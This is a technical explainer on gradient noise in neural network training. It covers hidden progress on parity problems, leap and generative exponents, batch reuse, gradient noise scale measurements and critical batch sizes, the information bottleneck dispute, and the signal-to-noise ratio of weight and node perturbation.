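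*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) shows how the first gradient can reveal the relevant bits. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit starts with all its weights at 1 and receives an odd number of bits $x_i$, each ±1. Its loss falls as its output becomes more correlated with the label $y$. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1. Up to sign, the gradient for weight $i$ is the average of $y\,x_i$ over all inputs, counting inputs that leave the unit inactive as zero.

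If bit $i$ is relevant, multiplying the label by $x_i$ cancels that bit and leaves the parity of the other $k-1$ relevant bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, the product is a parity of $k+1$ bits. For even $k$, a majority vote correlates more strongly with the smaller parity, so relevant bits get steeper slopes. The exact sizes for 31 bits are as follows.

| Relevant bits | Slope for a relevant bit | Slope for an irrelevant bit | Examples needed to reduce the noise to the difference |
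|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | about 100 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.00028 | about 100,000 |

In general, the difference shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so the number of examples needed to detect it grows as $n^{k-1}$, the same power as for a hidden direction with information exponent $k$.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on problems with $n$ = 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which $k$ = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. The designs ranged from ordinary two-layer networks to a single unit with a sine-wave activation. Each design solved each problem within 100,000 steps in at least 20% of trials, for at least one learning rate and at batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with the Adam optimizer and batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, although the power rose on larger problems.

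Accuracy usually stayed near 50% for most of training and then jumped to 100%. During the plateau, the loss barely moved, but the largest change in any weight since the start kept growing, which Barak and colleagues call *hidden progress*. Two other results also suggest that training didn't find the right bits by luck. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but in a million trials Barak and colleagues saw no run finish much earlier than the typical one. The finishing time also depended mostly on the initial weights and very little on which examples SGD drew.

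They explain the jump with a simplified network that multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own block of inputs. If each block contains one relevant bit, the average gradient for a relevant weight is the product of the other $k-1$ relevant weights. When these weights all equal $a$, each grows at a rate of $a^{k-1}$, so growth is slow until the weights are large and then very fast. The same feedback occurs with the overlap $m$. Accuracy rises only once the relevant weights stand out from the irrelevant ones. For $k\ge3$ and idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the share of training time spent at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the blocks get larger.

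The theorem for ordinary two-layer networks covers fewer cases than the experiments. It requires a special initialization, an even $k$ and batches of order $n^k$, but in the experiments, training worked even with a batch size of 1.

### Leap complexity

Knowing part of a parity doesn't help predict the label, but some other functions of the same bits are much easier to learn in stages. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with *leap complexity*. Any function of ±1 bits can be written as a weighted sum of products of bits. If these products are put in an order, each one adds some number of bits that haven't appeared in earlier products. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any product adds, for the order that makes this largest number as small as possible.

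Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass SGD takes about $d^{\max(\mathrm{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps when the input has $d$ bits and a fixed number of them matter. These are the predictions for $d=100$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1 | 100 |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | 1 million |
| $z_1+z_2z_3z_4z_5$ | 4 | 1 million |
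| $z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$ | 6 | 10 billion |
| $z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$ | 3 | 10,000 |

In the first target, the initial gradient clearly shows $z_1$. Once the network has a large weight on that bit, the product $z_1z_2$ gives the second bit a gradient of ordinary size. The network learns the remaining bits of the "staircase" in the same way. With $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ alone, it has to find all four bits at once. In the last row, adding a product of three bits makes the prediction a million times smaller than in the row above, because the network can find those three bits more easily and then use them to find the rest.

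The initial gradient alone therefore can't predict the total time. It shows $z_1$ equally clearly for the first and third targets, but the third should take 10,000 times as long to learn.

Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on a sum of four products involving 14 of 100 bits, with successive leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the products one after another, with plateaus in between, as the theory predicts. They prove a version of the conjecture only for certain targets with Gaussian inputs, learned by a two-layer network that trains one layer at a time. Even the full conjecture excludes rare combinations of weights on the products.

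Transformers can face a similar obstacle when learning compositions of $k$ functions. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) argues informally that partial solutions are again uncorrelated with the full target. A learner that only uses correlations with the target needs resources exponential in $k$.

### Transforming the labels

The information exponent applies to SGD that minimizes squared error and uses each example once. A learner that first transforms the label may get a much stronger signal.

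Take $y=z^3-3z$, which has an information exponent of 3. For Gaussian $z$, the average of $yz$ is zero, so the label has no simple correlation with the hidden direction. But the average of $y^3z$ is 324. Replacing every label with its cube therefore lowers the exponent to 1, and for $d=1{,}000$ the number of examples falls from about a million to about a thousand, ignoring constants. (The constants can be large, since cubing the labels also makes the extreme ones much larger.)

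*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the *generative exponent* $k^*$ as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials that aren't constant, whatever their degree, but it is 4 for $z^2e^{-z^2}$. The generative exponent can be finite even when the information exponent is infinite. For example, if the label is $z$ times independent Gaussian noise, its average is zero for every input, so the information exponent is infinite, but squaring the label lowers it to 2.

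Damian and colleagues prove that for $k^*\ge2$, a statistical query algorithm with a polynomial number of queries needs on the order of $d^{k^*/2}$ examples, under the usual conversion from query accuracy to sample size. They also give an efficient algorithm that matches this bound. With unlimited computing time, on the order of $d$ examples are enough. For $d=1{,}000$ and $k^*=4$, these amounts are about a million and about a thousand examples, respectively. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) reports that heavy label noise can create large gaps even at $k^*=2$.

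Damian and colleagues cite earlier work that reduces the number of examples needed from $d^{k-1}$ to $d^{k/2}$ without transforming the labels. It does this by smoothing the loss, which means averaging it over nearby parameter values. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=4$, the number falls from a billion to a million.

### Using a batch twice

SGD can transform labels without any change to the loss if it takes two steps on the same examples. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with one unit $\sigma(w\cdot x)$, one example and a start at $w=0$. They keep only the part of the gradient that involves the label. The first step gives

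$$w_1=\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,y\,x.$$

On the same example, the input to the unit is now $\eta\,\sigma'(0)\,|x|^2\,y$. Since $|x|^2$ is about $d$, a learning rate of $c/d$ makes this input about $c\,\sigma'(0)\,y$, a multiple of the label. The second step then adds

$$\eta\,y\,\sigma'\big(c\,\sigma'(0)\,y\big)\,x.$$

For a curved activation function, this expression contains terms in $y^2$, $y^3$ and higher powers, one of which may have a lower information exponent than $y$. On a fresh example, the input $w_1\cdot x$ would be unrelated to that example's label, so the effect would disappear.

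*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples. With the target $z^3-3z$, two steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction, but the overlap stayed close to zero when every step used a fresh batch. Neither method worked within a few steps for $z^4-6z^2+3$. This function is even, so $v$ and $-v$ produce the same labels, and no transformation of the label can distinguish them.

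Targets that are even functions need more steps but not many more examples. Lee and colleagues prove that SGD with reused batches can learn any single-index polynomial from about $d$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that about $d^{k^*-1}$ examples are enough for functions with a higher generative exponent $k^*$. The proof trains the two layers separately and uses specially chosen activation functions. In their experiment, an ordinary ReLU network with 1,024 units also learned $z^3-3z$ by training repeatedly on a set of examples whose size was roughly proportional to $d$. One-pass training failed to find the direction even with far more data.

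Reuse helps only if the learning rate is large enough, because the higher powers of $y$ come with higher powers of $\eta$. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, prove that as the learning rate of the first step on each batch shrinks, the number of examples needed rises from order $d^{k^*-1}$ (or order $d$ if $k^*=1$) to order $d^{k-1}$. This may explain why the best known bounds for gradient descent with infinitely small steps still depend on the information exponent, even though it constantly reuses the whole dataset.

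Tsiolis and colleagues also found a way to get the $y^2$ term without reusing data or changing the squared-error loss. On each example, their method updates the output layer first, at a higher learning rate, and then the hidden layer. For $z^3-3z$, the square of the label has an information exponent of 2, so the method needs only slightly more than order $d$ examples. They cite earlier work that avoids the information exponent by choosing a different loss.

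Repeated data can also speed up transformer training. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers on parities of half the input bits and found that with a fixed number of steps, more distinct examples could reduce the final accuracy. In one comparison, a wider transformer with 240,000 examples and 20,000 steps did worse than a narrower one with 8,000 examples and 10,000 steps. Training accuracy stayed low on the larger datasets too, so the problem was slow optimization, not overfitting. The effect weakened but did not vanish when Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data. The experiment doesn't establish that implicit label transformations are the cause.

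### Many small jumps make a smooth curve

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows how a large number of sudden jumps in single tasks can add up to a smooth loss curve. The curve falls as a power of the amount of training, as the loss curves of large language models tend to do.

Their target is a sum of many single-index functions with perpendicular hidden directions. All of them use the same even function, with an information exponent $k$ above 2, and the $p$-th has strength $p^{-\beta}$. Ren and colleagues prove that a two-layer network learns each direction abruptly, at a time proportional to

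$$p^{\beta}\,d^{\,k/2-1}/\eta.$$

With $\beta=1$, the tenth direction takes about ten times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth a hundred times as long. After the network learns the first $p$ directions, the remaining loss is the sum of the squared strengths of the others, which is 0.095 for $p=10$ and 0.010 for $p=100$. The total loss therefore falls roughly as one over the training time. For general $\beta>1/2$, it falls as $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$ until the network has learned as many directions as its hidden units can represent.

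In this model, the information exponent sets the length of the delay, and the components' strengths set the slope of the curve. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and separate components whose strengths follow a power law. Applying it to language models would require showing that the skills they learn have a similar structure.

### A test on transformers

The basic single-index theory does not cover sequences of tokens, which are what transformers read. *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (2025) defines a "sequence information exponent" for a single attention layer and proves that information about each token's position can help SGD learn faster.

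In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) tested a more direct prediction, based on the SNR of individual weights. They trained small transformers on sentences from artificial grammars with a vocabulary of $V$ symbols. In the simplest version, a hidden symbol produces two tokens, and the model has to predict the second from the first. Each hidden symbol can produce many different pairs in a dense grammar, but nearly always produces one of a few pairs in a sparse grammar.

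The prediction comes from a simpler model, a table with one weight for each pair of tokens, trained with Adam. Adam divides each slope by its typical size, so when noise dominates, a weight whose slope has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ moves by about $\eta\mu\sqrt B/s$ per step, which is the learning rate $\eta$ times the square root of the weight's own SNR.

In a sparse grammar, only about one example in $V$ contains the right first token for a given weight. This reduces the mean slope by a factor of $V$ but the noise by only $\sqrt V$, so the learning time should grow as $\sqrt V$. In a dense grammar, the two tokens are only weakly correlated, which makes the slope smaller. But the weight also has less distance to cover, and the two effects cancel, leaving a learning time proportional to $V$. Plain SGD doesn't divide by the noise, so the same calculation gives learning times proportional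 to $V$ for sparse grammars and $V^2$ for dense ones.

The transformers' learning times followed both predictions for Adam as $V$ rose from 32 to 256. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta then used four-token sentences, in which a root symbol produces two hidden symbols and each of these produces two tokens. The model had to predict the last token from the other three.

| Grammar and stage | Predicted power of $V$ | Measured power of $V$ |
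|---|---|---|
| Sparse, all in one stage | 0.5 | 0.44 ± 0.03 |
| Dense, using the neighbouring token | 1 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| Dense, using the first two tokens as well | none | 3.04 ± 0.34 |

The measured powers are based on the time at which the loss had covered half the distance to its final value for that stage. For the first stage of the dense grammar, raising the threshold to 90% increases the power to 1.45.

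The theory doesn't explain the second stage of training on the dense grammar. Doubling the vocabulary doubles the length of the first stage but makes the second about eight times as long. With 48 symbols, the model spent about a thousand times as long on the plateau as it had needed to reach it, so the SNR calculation accounted for only a tiny part of total training time.

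## What do measurements of gradient noise in real networks show?

The problems in the previous section were artificial, so theorists could derive formulas for the gradient and its noise. No such formulas exist for photographs or web text, but researchers can measure the noise during training with very little extra computation. They usually report it as the gradient noise scale, an estimate of how many examples a batch needs for the signal to match the noise.

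### Deriving the noise scale

The earlier bound on the progress of one step used a single limit on curvature for every direction. McCandlish and colleagues use the actual curvature instead. The Hessian matrix $H$ records how each slope changes as each parameter moves. To second order, a step of length $\eta$ against a gradient estimate $V$ gives a loss of

$$f(\theta-\eta V)\approx f(\theta)-\eta\,G^{T}V+\tfrac12\eta^2\,V^{T}HV.$$

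Averaging over batches, whose gradients have covariance $\Sigma/B$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}f(\theta-\eta V)\approx f(\theta)-\eta|G|^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\Big(G^{T}HG+\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\Big).$$

The best learning rate and the progress that it brings are

$$\eta=\frac{\eta_{\max}}{1+\mathcal{B}/B},\qquad \text{progress}=\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1+\mathcal{B}/B},\qquad \mathcal{B}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{T}HG},$$

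where $\eta_{\max}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ are the values without noise. $\mathcal{B}$ is the full noise scale. A batch of that size makes half as much progress per step as the true gradient would.

Computing with the Hessian of a large network is expensive. If the loss curves equally in all directions, $H$ cancels and leaves the simplified noise scale,

$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2},$$

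which is the inverse of the SNR at batch size one. Nearly all published measurements use this version.

For the four gradients in the first section, the simplified noise scale is 4. The full noise scale is 7.9 if the loss curves ten times as sharply along the second parameter as along the first, and 2.7 if the reverse is true. The simplified version can therefore be too low or too high. McCandlish and colleagues found that the two versions usually differ by a small constant factor, but they report the full version for only one task, where it gave the better prediction.

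### Two batch sizes are enough

Recall that the expected squared length of a batch gradient is $|G|^2+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/B$. Measuring it at two batch sizes gives two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

$$|G|^2=\frac{B_2|G_2|^2-B_1|G_1|^2}{B_2-B_1},\qquad \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)=\frac{|G_1|^2-|G_2|^2}{1/B_1-1/B_2}.$$

In the same example, the average squared length is 25 for a batch of one and 10 for a batch of four. The formulas correctly give (40 − 25)/3 = 5 for the signal and 15/0.75 = 20 for the variance.

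Large training runs already produce both measurements. Each processor computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and the processors then average these gradients. The gradient lengths before and after averaging are the small-batch and large-batch measurements.

A single pair of measurements is unreliable, because the estimate of the signal, $|G|^2$, is a small difference between two large numbers. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) compared batches of 1 and 64 documents and sometimes got a negative estimate, so they averaged the signal and the variance separately over 4,096 batches before taking their ratio.

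### Steps against examples

If the noise scale stayed constant during training, reaching a given loss with batches of size $B$ would take $S=S_{\min}(1+\mathcal{B}/B)$ steps. The number of examples is $B$ times as large, which equals $E_{\min}(1+B/\mathcal{B})$ with $E_{\min}=\mathcal{B}S_{\min}$. It follows that

$$\Big(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\Big)\Big(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\Big)=1.$$

A batch equal to the noise scale needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. A batch a tenth of that size needs 11 times the minimum steps but only 1.1 times the minimum examples. A batch ten times the noise scale needs 1.1 times the minimum steps and 11 times the minimum examples.

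McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$. To find it, they trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the learning rate for each, counted the steps and examples needed to reach a set of goals, and fitted the curve above. The noise scale predicts this number from only one run.

### The first measurements

McCandlish and colleagues tested the prediction in 2018. The table gives their averages over whole training runs. The units are images for the first six rows, tokens for the text and frames for the games.

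| Task | Noise scale at the start | Average noise scale | Average critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50 | 900 | 200 |
| Classifying house numbers (SVHN) | 300 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Classifying small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 400 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 4,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Compressing and redrawing house numbers | 2 | 2 | 40 |
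| The same with added randomness | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 1,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Atari games | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

The critical batch size varied by a factor of more than 100,000 between tasks, and the noise scale was always within a factor of about 20 of it, so the noise scale worked well as a rough guide to the batch size for a new task. It was too high for all four classifiers and too low for both networks that reconstruct images, and McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for this pattern.

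They also proposed that harder tasks have larger noise scales because their examples have less in common. Five-against-five Dota has a wider variety of situations than the one-against-one game, and its noise scale is 80 times as large. However, they wrote in a footnote that they do not expect gradient noise to be the main difference between easy and hard tasks.

### OpenGNS

The first open dataset of noise-scale measurements appeared eight years later. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the simplified noise scale throughout 433 training runs, using about 200,000 hours of processor time.

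| Type of model | Runs | Parameters | Training data per run | Largest noise scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (ResNet-18) | 180 | 11–179 million | 10 million images | tens of thousands of images |
| Language models (GPT) | 178 | 22 million to 1 billion | 20 billion tokens | about a million tokens |
| Image generators (diffusion transformers) | 75 | 11–169 million | 51 million images | hundreds of images |

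All the models used AdamW. Within each type, the sizes differed only in width. The researchers used muP, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that settings tuned on a narrow network also work for a wide one.

Changing the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16, with the model, data and batch size fixed, changed a language model's noise scale by nearly a factor of ten. Learning rates that were too low inflated it. But when Aach and colleagues picked the best learning rate for each batch size, the noise scale followed almost the same course at batch sizes up to 16 times apart. For the language models and image generators, quadrupling the batch size and doubling the learning rate left the curves nearly unchanged.

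Narrow and wide models had roughly equal noise scales at the same training loss. Larger models ended training with higher noise scales mainly because they reached a lower loss. McCandlish and colleagues had found the same in LSTMs, an older type of language model. A small model can therefore give a useful estimate of a large model's noise scale, at least up to the billion parameters that Aach and colleagues tested.

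The link to the critical batch size was less consistent. Aach and colleagues define the critical size as the point at which training needs 20% more examples than at the smallest batch size. By this definition, the noise scale tended to be higher than the critical size for the classifiers and lower for the language models and image generators. The same pattern held when they allowed 10%, 30% or 50% more examples, although the gap nearly closed for the classifiers at 50%.

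The classifiers' result is roughly what the theory predicts. A batch of size $B$ needs $1+B/\mathcal{B}$ times the minimum number of examples, so an overhead of 20% should occur at a fifth of the noise scale. Even if the theory were exact, the noise scale would look five times too high by this definition, and twice too high with an overhead of 50%. (McCandlish and colleagues' definition allows 100%.)

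The same calculation makes the results for the generative models harder to explain. With an overhead of 10%, the predicted critical batch size is a tenth of the noise scale, but the measured size still tended to be larger than the noise scale, and so more than ten times the predicted size.

Aach and colleagues suspect that the cause is uneven curvature, which the simplified noise scale ignores. In text, a few words are very common and most are rare, and earlier work had linked this imbalance to uneven curvature. The optimizer may also matter, since the theory describes SGD and the measurements use gradients from before AdamW rescales them. But the classifiers were also trained with AdamW, so the optimizer alone can't explain the difference between the tasks.

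### Measuring the critical batch size directly

Merrill and colleagues measured the critical batch size directly, without using the theory. They took saved checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training several copies of each checkpoint with different batch sizes, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. After 2 billion tokens, they compared the losses. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one at which the loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

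In both models, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The gradient noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude and, for the larger model, didn't follow a similar course over time. Merrill and colleagues conclude that the noise scale is not a reliable substitute for measuring the critical batch size directly.

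Part of this gap comes from the definition. Aach and colleagues point out that recovering a given loss is a looser requirement than using few extra examples, and is closer to finding the largest batch size that doesn't spoil training. The length of the test may also affect the result, since two billion tokens are only about 120 steps at the largest of these batch sizes. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that a longer test could give a higher value.

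They then used the measurements to plan a new run of the 1-billion-parameter model. The batch size started at 1,024 documents and doubled after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, out of 658 billion in total.

| Batch size in documents | Steps saved | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.549 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.543 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.551 |

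Raising the batch size in stages saved many steps without visibly increasing training loss. The evidence that a large batch does harm early in training is weaker, because all three losses are within 0.01 of each other, which Merrill and colleagues treat as a tie. The small-batch run did best on a set of test questions, and the large-batch run did worst.

Some researchers now set the batch size without measuring any noise. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that others had fitted to training runs, in which the critical batch size is $22.91\,D^{0.47}$, where $D$ is the total number of training tokens. This gives about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. The researchers then subtract 20% for safety and round down to a power of two.

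### Is the noise scale a measure of difficulty?

The 2018 table partly supports the idea that harder tasks have noisier gradients. Photographs have a far larger noise scale than handwritten digits, and among the Atari games, Pong was both the easiest and one of the least noisy. But difficulty does not reliably predict noise scale. House numbers have twice the noise scale of CIFAR-10, although they are easier for most networks to classify.

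The training objective can affect the noise scale more than the data does. On the same pictures of house numbers, the average noise scale was 4,000 for a classifier and 2 for a network trained to reconstruct the pictures. McCandlish and colleagues had expected the classifier's to be larger, because a whole picture gives a network much more to learn from than a single label does. Comparisons between types of task also mix units, because the noise scale is counted in game frames for some tasks and in photographs or tokens for others, and these are not equivalent.

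The noise scale also changes a great deal within one task. On the Billion Word text, its average over the run was 150 times its initial value, even though predicting text had not become harder. It rose because the network had learned what most examples have in common, which left a smaller average gradient and more variation between the gradients of individual examples. Comparing noise scales at equal loss solves this problem for two models on the same data, but not for different tasks, because a loss of 2.5 on text has no equivalent in Atari.

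The noise scale also depends on the learning rate. McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio of learning rate to batch size the temperature of training. In the middle of two training runs, one on house numbers and one on text, they briefly lowered the temperature by a factor of 16. The noise scale rose by the same factor, then returned to about its old value when they restored the settings. At a lower temperature, the parameters settle closer to the minimum, where the true gradient is smaller.

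A model with one parameter shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the loss is a parabola with curvature $h$ and that each example's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$. SGD with a small fixed learning rate ends up hovering around the minimum, where the squared true gradient averages about $\eta h\sigma^2/(2B)$. The noise scale is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\eta h\sigma^2/(2B)}=\frac{2B}{\eta h}.$$

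The variance of the data cancels out, so data that are a hundred times as noisy give the same noise scale. The parameter moves further from the minimum, and the true gradient grows to match the extra noise. With a batch of 128 and $\eta h=0.01$, the noise scale is 25,600 for any such dataset. Once training has levelled off, the measured noise scale can therefore depend more on the settings than on the task.

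Even a correct noise scale measures only one kind of difficulty. It indicates how many examples each step can use, but not the minimum number of steps. Dota's noise scale was roughly a thousand times that of Atari, but McCandlish and colleagues note that training a Dota agent took far fewer than a thousand times as many steps. Most of the extra work could be split across parallel processors.

The total can also hide a difficult part of a task. In the single-index problems of the previous section, the network had only one thing to learn, so a weak signal produced a very large noise scale at the start. A language model learns many things at once, and the easy ones supply most of the gradient, so a skill with almost no gradient would barely affect the total.

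### Two phases of training

The decline of the SNR during training has also been central to a dispute about why neural networks work on new data. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks to give yes-or-no answers about 12-bit patterns. The units used the tanh activation function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. For each layer, they compared the length of the average gradient with how much the gradient varied between batches.

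For about the first 350 passes through the data, called the drift phase, the average gradient was much larger than its variation. In the diffusion phase that followed, the variation was much larger than the average, and the weights moved almost at random.

They also estimated the mutual information between each layer's activity and the input by sorting every unit's output into 30 equal intervals. This information fell during the diffusion phase, while the layers kept most of their information about the answer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that gradient noise causes this "compression" by pushing the weights towards the most random arrangement that still fits the data. They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

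Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment and varied its parts in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), a reply first presented in 2018.

| Change to the experiment | Did the SNR drop? | Did the layers compress? |
|---|---|---|
| None (tanh units) | Yes | Yes |
| ReLU units | Yes, in every layer | No, apart from the output layer |
| Three-neuron linear network | Yes | No |

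The SNR can drop without compression, as it did in the ReLU and linear networks. Saxe and colleagues also trained tanh networks with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, and the layers still compressed, so gradient noise did not cause that compression.

Saxe and colleagues trace the compression to the shape of tanh and the method of measurement. As the weights grow, more outputs approach −1 or 1 and fall into the outermost intervals, and the estimate treats outputs in the same interval as equal. Narrowing the intervals near the two ends made the compression disappear in most layers. Without intervals or added noise, the mutual information between the input and a layer of continuous outputs is generally infinite, so any finite figure depends on the choice of intervals or noise. Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks performed well on new data without compressing,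 while others compressed but performed badly.

The claim about gradients held up, since the SNR dropped in every setting that Saxe and colleagues examined. They explain that the weights start small and increasing them reduces the loss on nearly all examples, so the gradients point in similar directions. Near a minimum, the gradients point in different directions, as in the earlier example of estimating a mean. Researchers had described these two phases by 1998, and Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that such a transition is to be expected. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that the SNR falls more slowly in a network that can fit all its training data, because its individual gradients shrink too.

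The boundary between the phases also depends on the batch size. A batch's SNR falls below 1 when the noise scale rises above the batch size $B$. The well-tuned language models in OpenGNS ended with noise scales between about 500,000 and 1 million tokens. Models trained with batches of 131,000 tokens therefore finished with an SNR between about 0.13 and 0.26, in the diffusion phase. Those trained with batches of 2.1 million tokens finished with an SNR between 2 and 4, so by this measure they never left the drift phase, but they reached a similar loss to the models trained with smaller batches.

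## Why are policy gradients so noisy?

A policy gradient is noisy because a reward is a single number that depends on many random choices. The reward measures how well the whole combination worked, but not which choices helped. The more random choices an episode contains, the more of each update is noise. In the 2018 measurements, the largest noise scales came from Dota 2, which the networks learned to play from rewards.

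### One number for many parameters

Roberts and Tedrake, whose ratio appeared in the first section, study an especially simple policy gradient called weight perturbation. It adds a small random vector $z$ to the parameters $w$ and compares the resulting cost $J$ (a negative reward) with the cost at $w$:

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\big[J(w+z)-J(w)\big]\,z.$$

If the perturbation $z$ lowers the cost, the parameters move in its direction, and if it raises the cost, they move the opposite way. Roberts and Tedrake point out that this is a form of REINFORCE when $z$ is Gaussian. The action is then the choice of a whole set of parameters.

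For small perturbations, the cost changes by $G\cdot z$, where $G$ is the true gradient, so the update is $-\eta\,(G\cdot z)\,z$. Suppose the first coordinate axis points along $G$. Then $G\cdot z$ is $|G|z_1$, and apart from a constant, the update has a component $z_1^2$ along the gradient and a component $z_1z_i$ in each of the other $N-1$ directions. If each entry of $z$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $z_1^4$ is $3\sigma^4$ and the average of $z_1^2z_i^2$ is $\sigma^4$. The power along the gradient divided by the power across it is therefore

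$$\frac{3\sigma^4}{(N-1)\,\sigma^4}=\frac{3}{N-1}.$$

The SNR for the same method is $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, it is about one in a million, even though the costs are measured without error.

Roberts and Tedrake varied the number of parameters from 2 to 10 on bowl-shaped cost functions. They used a perfectly round bowl and 150 randomly generated ones, and averaged 15,000 runs of 100 steps each. The cost fell less as the number of parameters increased.

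Real measurements of the cost also contain errors. Suppose that each has a random error $v$ with variance $\sigma_v^2$, and that the learner subtracts a baseline $b$ instead of the exact cost $J(w)$. Roberts and Tedrake's ratio becomes

$$\frac{\varphi+3}{(N-1)(\varphi+1)},\qquad \varphi=\frac{(J(w)-b)^2+\sigma_v^2}{\sigma^2|G|^2}.$$

The numerator of $\varphi$ contains every part of the measured difference that is unrelated to the perturbation. The best baseline is therefore the expected cost, $b=J(w)$, which removes the first term. If the cost is about 100 and a perturbation typically changes it by 1, leaving out the baseline gives $\varphi = 10{,}000$. With ten parameters, the SNR then falls from 1/11 to about 1/100,000.

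As $\varphi$ grows, the update turns into a random walk. The SNR, $1/(N+1+N\varphi)$, falls to zero, but Roberts and Tedrake's ratio falls only to $1/(N-1)$, a third of its noise-free value, because it counts steps in the wrong direction as signal. These are the values for ten parameters.

| $\varphi$ | Power along over power across | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.113 | 0.001 |
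| Infinite (random walk) | 0.111 | 0 |

Larger perturbations reduce $\varphi$, but if they are too large, the cost no longer changes in proportion to them. Each problem therefore has a best perturbation size. Roberts and Tedrake used this to tune the five adjustable parameters of a flapping plate's motion in water. They chose perturbations of fixed length and random direction, and found locally optimal motions in as little as 15 minutes.

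### What backpropagation saves

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, finds the slope for every parameter from one example. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated how much time this saves in a linear network with $N$ inputs and $M$ outputs. They also compared node perturbation, which adds noise to the $M$ outputs instead of the $MN$ weights. Node perturbation needs less trial and error than perturbing the weights because it uses the known effect of each weight on its output.

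With the best learning rate for each method, node perturbation is about $M$ times slower than backpropagation, and weight perturbation is about $N$ times slower than node perturbation. Werfel and colleagues confirmed their formulas in simulations with 20 inputs and 25 outputs. The last column follows from the formulas, assuming very small perturbations.

| Method | Random numbers added per example | Examples needed to cut the error a hundredfold |
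|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0 | about 100 |
| Node perturbation | 25 | about 2,700 |
| Weight perturbation | 500 | about 51,000 |

Backpropagation learns faster only because it can use a much larger learning rate. When Werfel and colleagues gave all three methods the same, very small rate, the learning curves were identical except for a small error that remained at the end. The average update is the same for each method, and the sideways movements barely affect the error if they are small enough.

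These figures are for inputs that vary equally in all directions, which Werfel and colleagues describe as a kind of worst case. If only a few directions matter, the problem is effectively smaller and perturbation methods fall less far behind. The slowdown factors also depend on the inputs and the target function, according to the 2005 journal version of the paper.

### Tuning a language model without backpropagation

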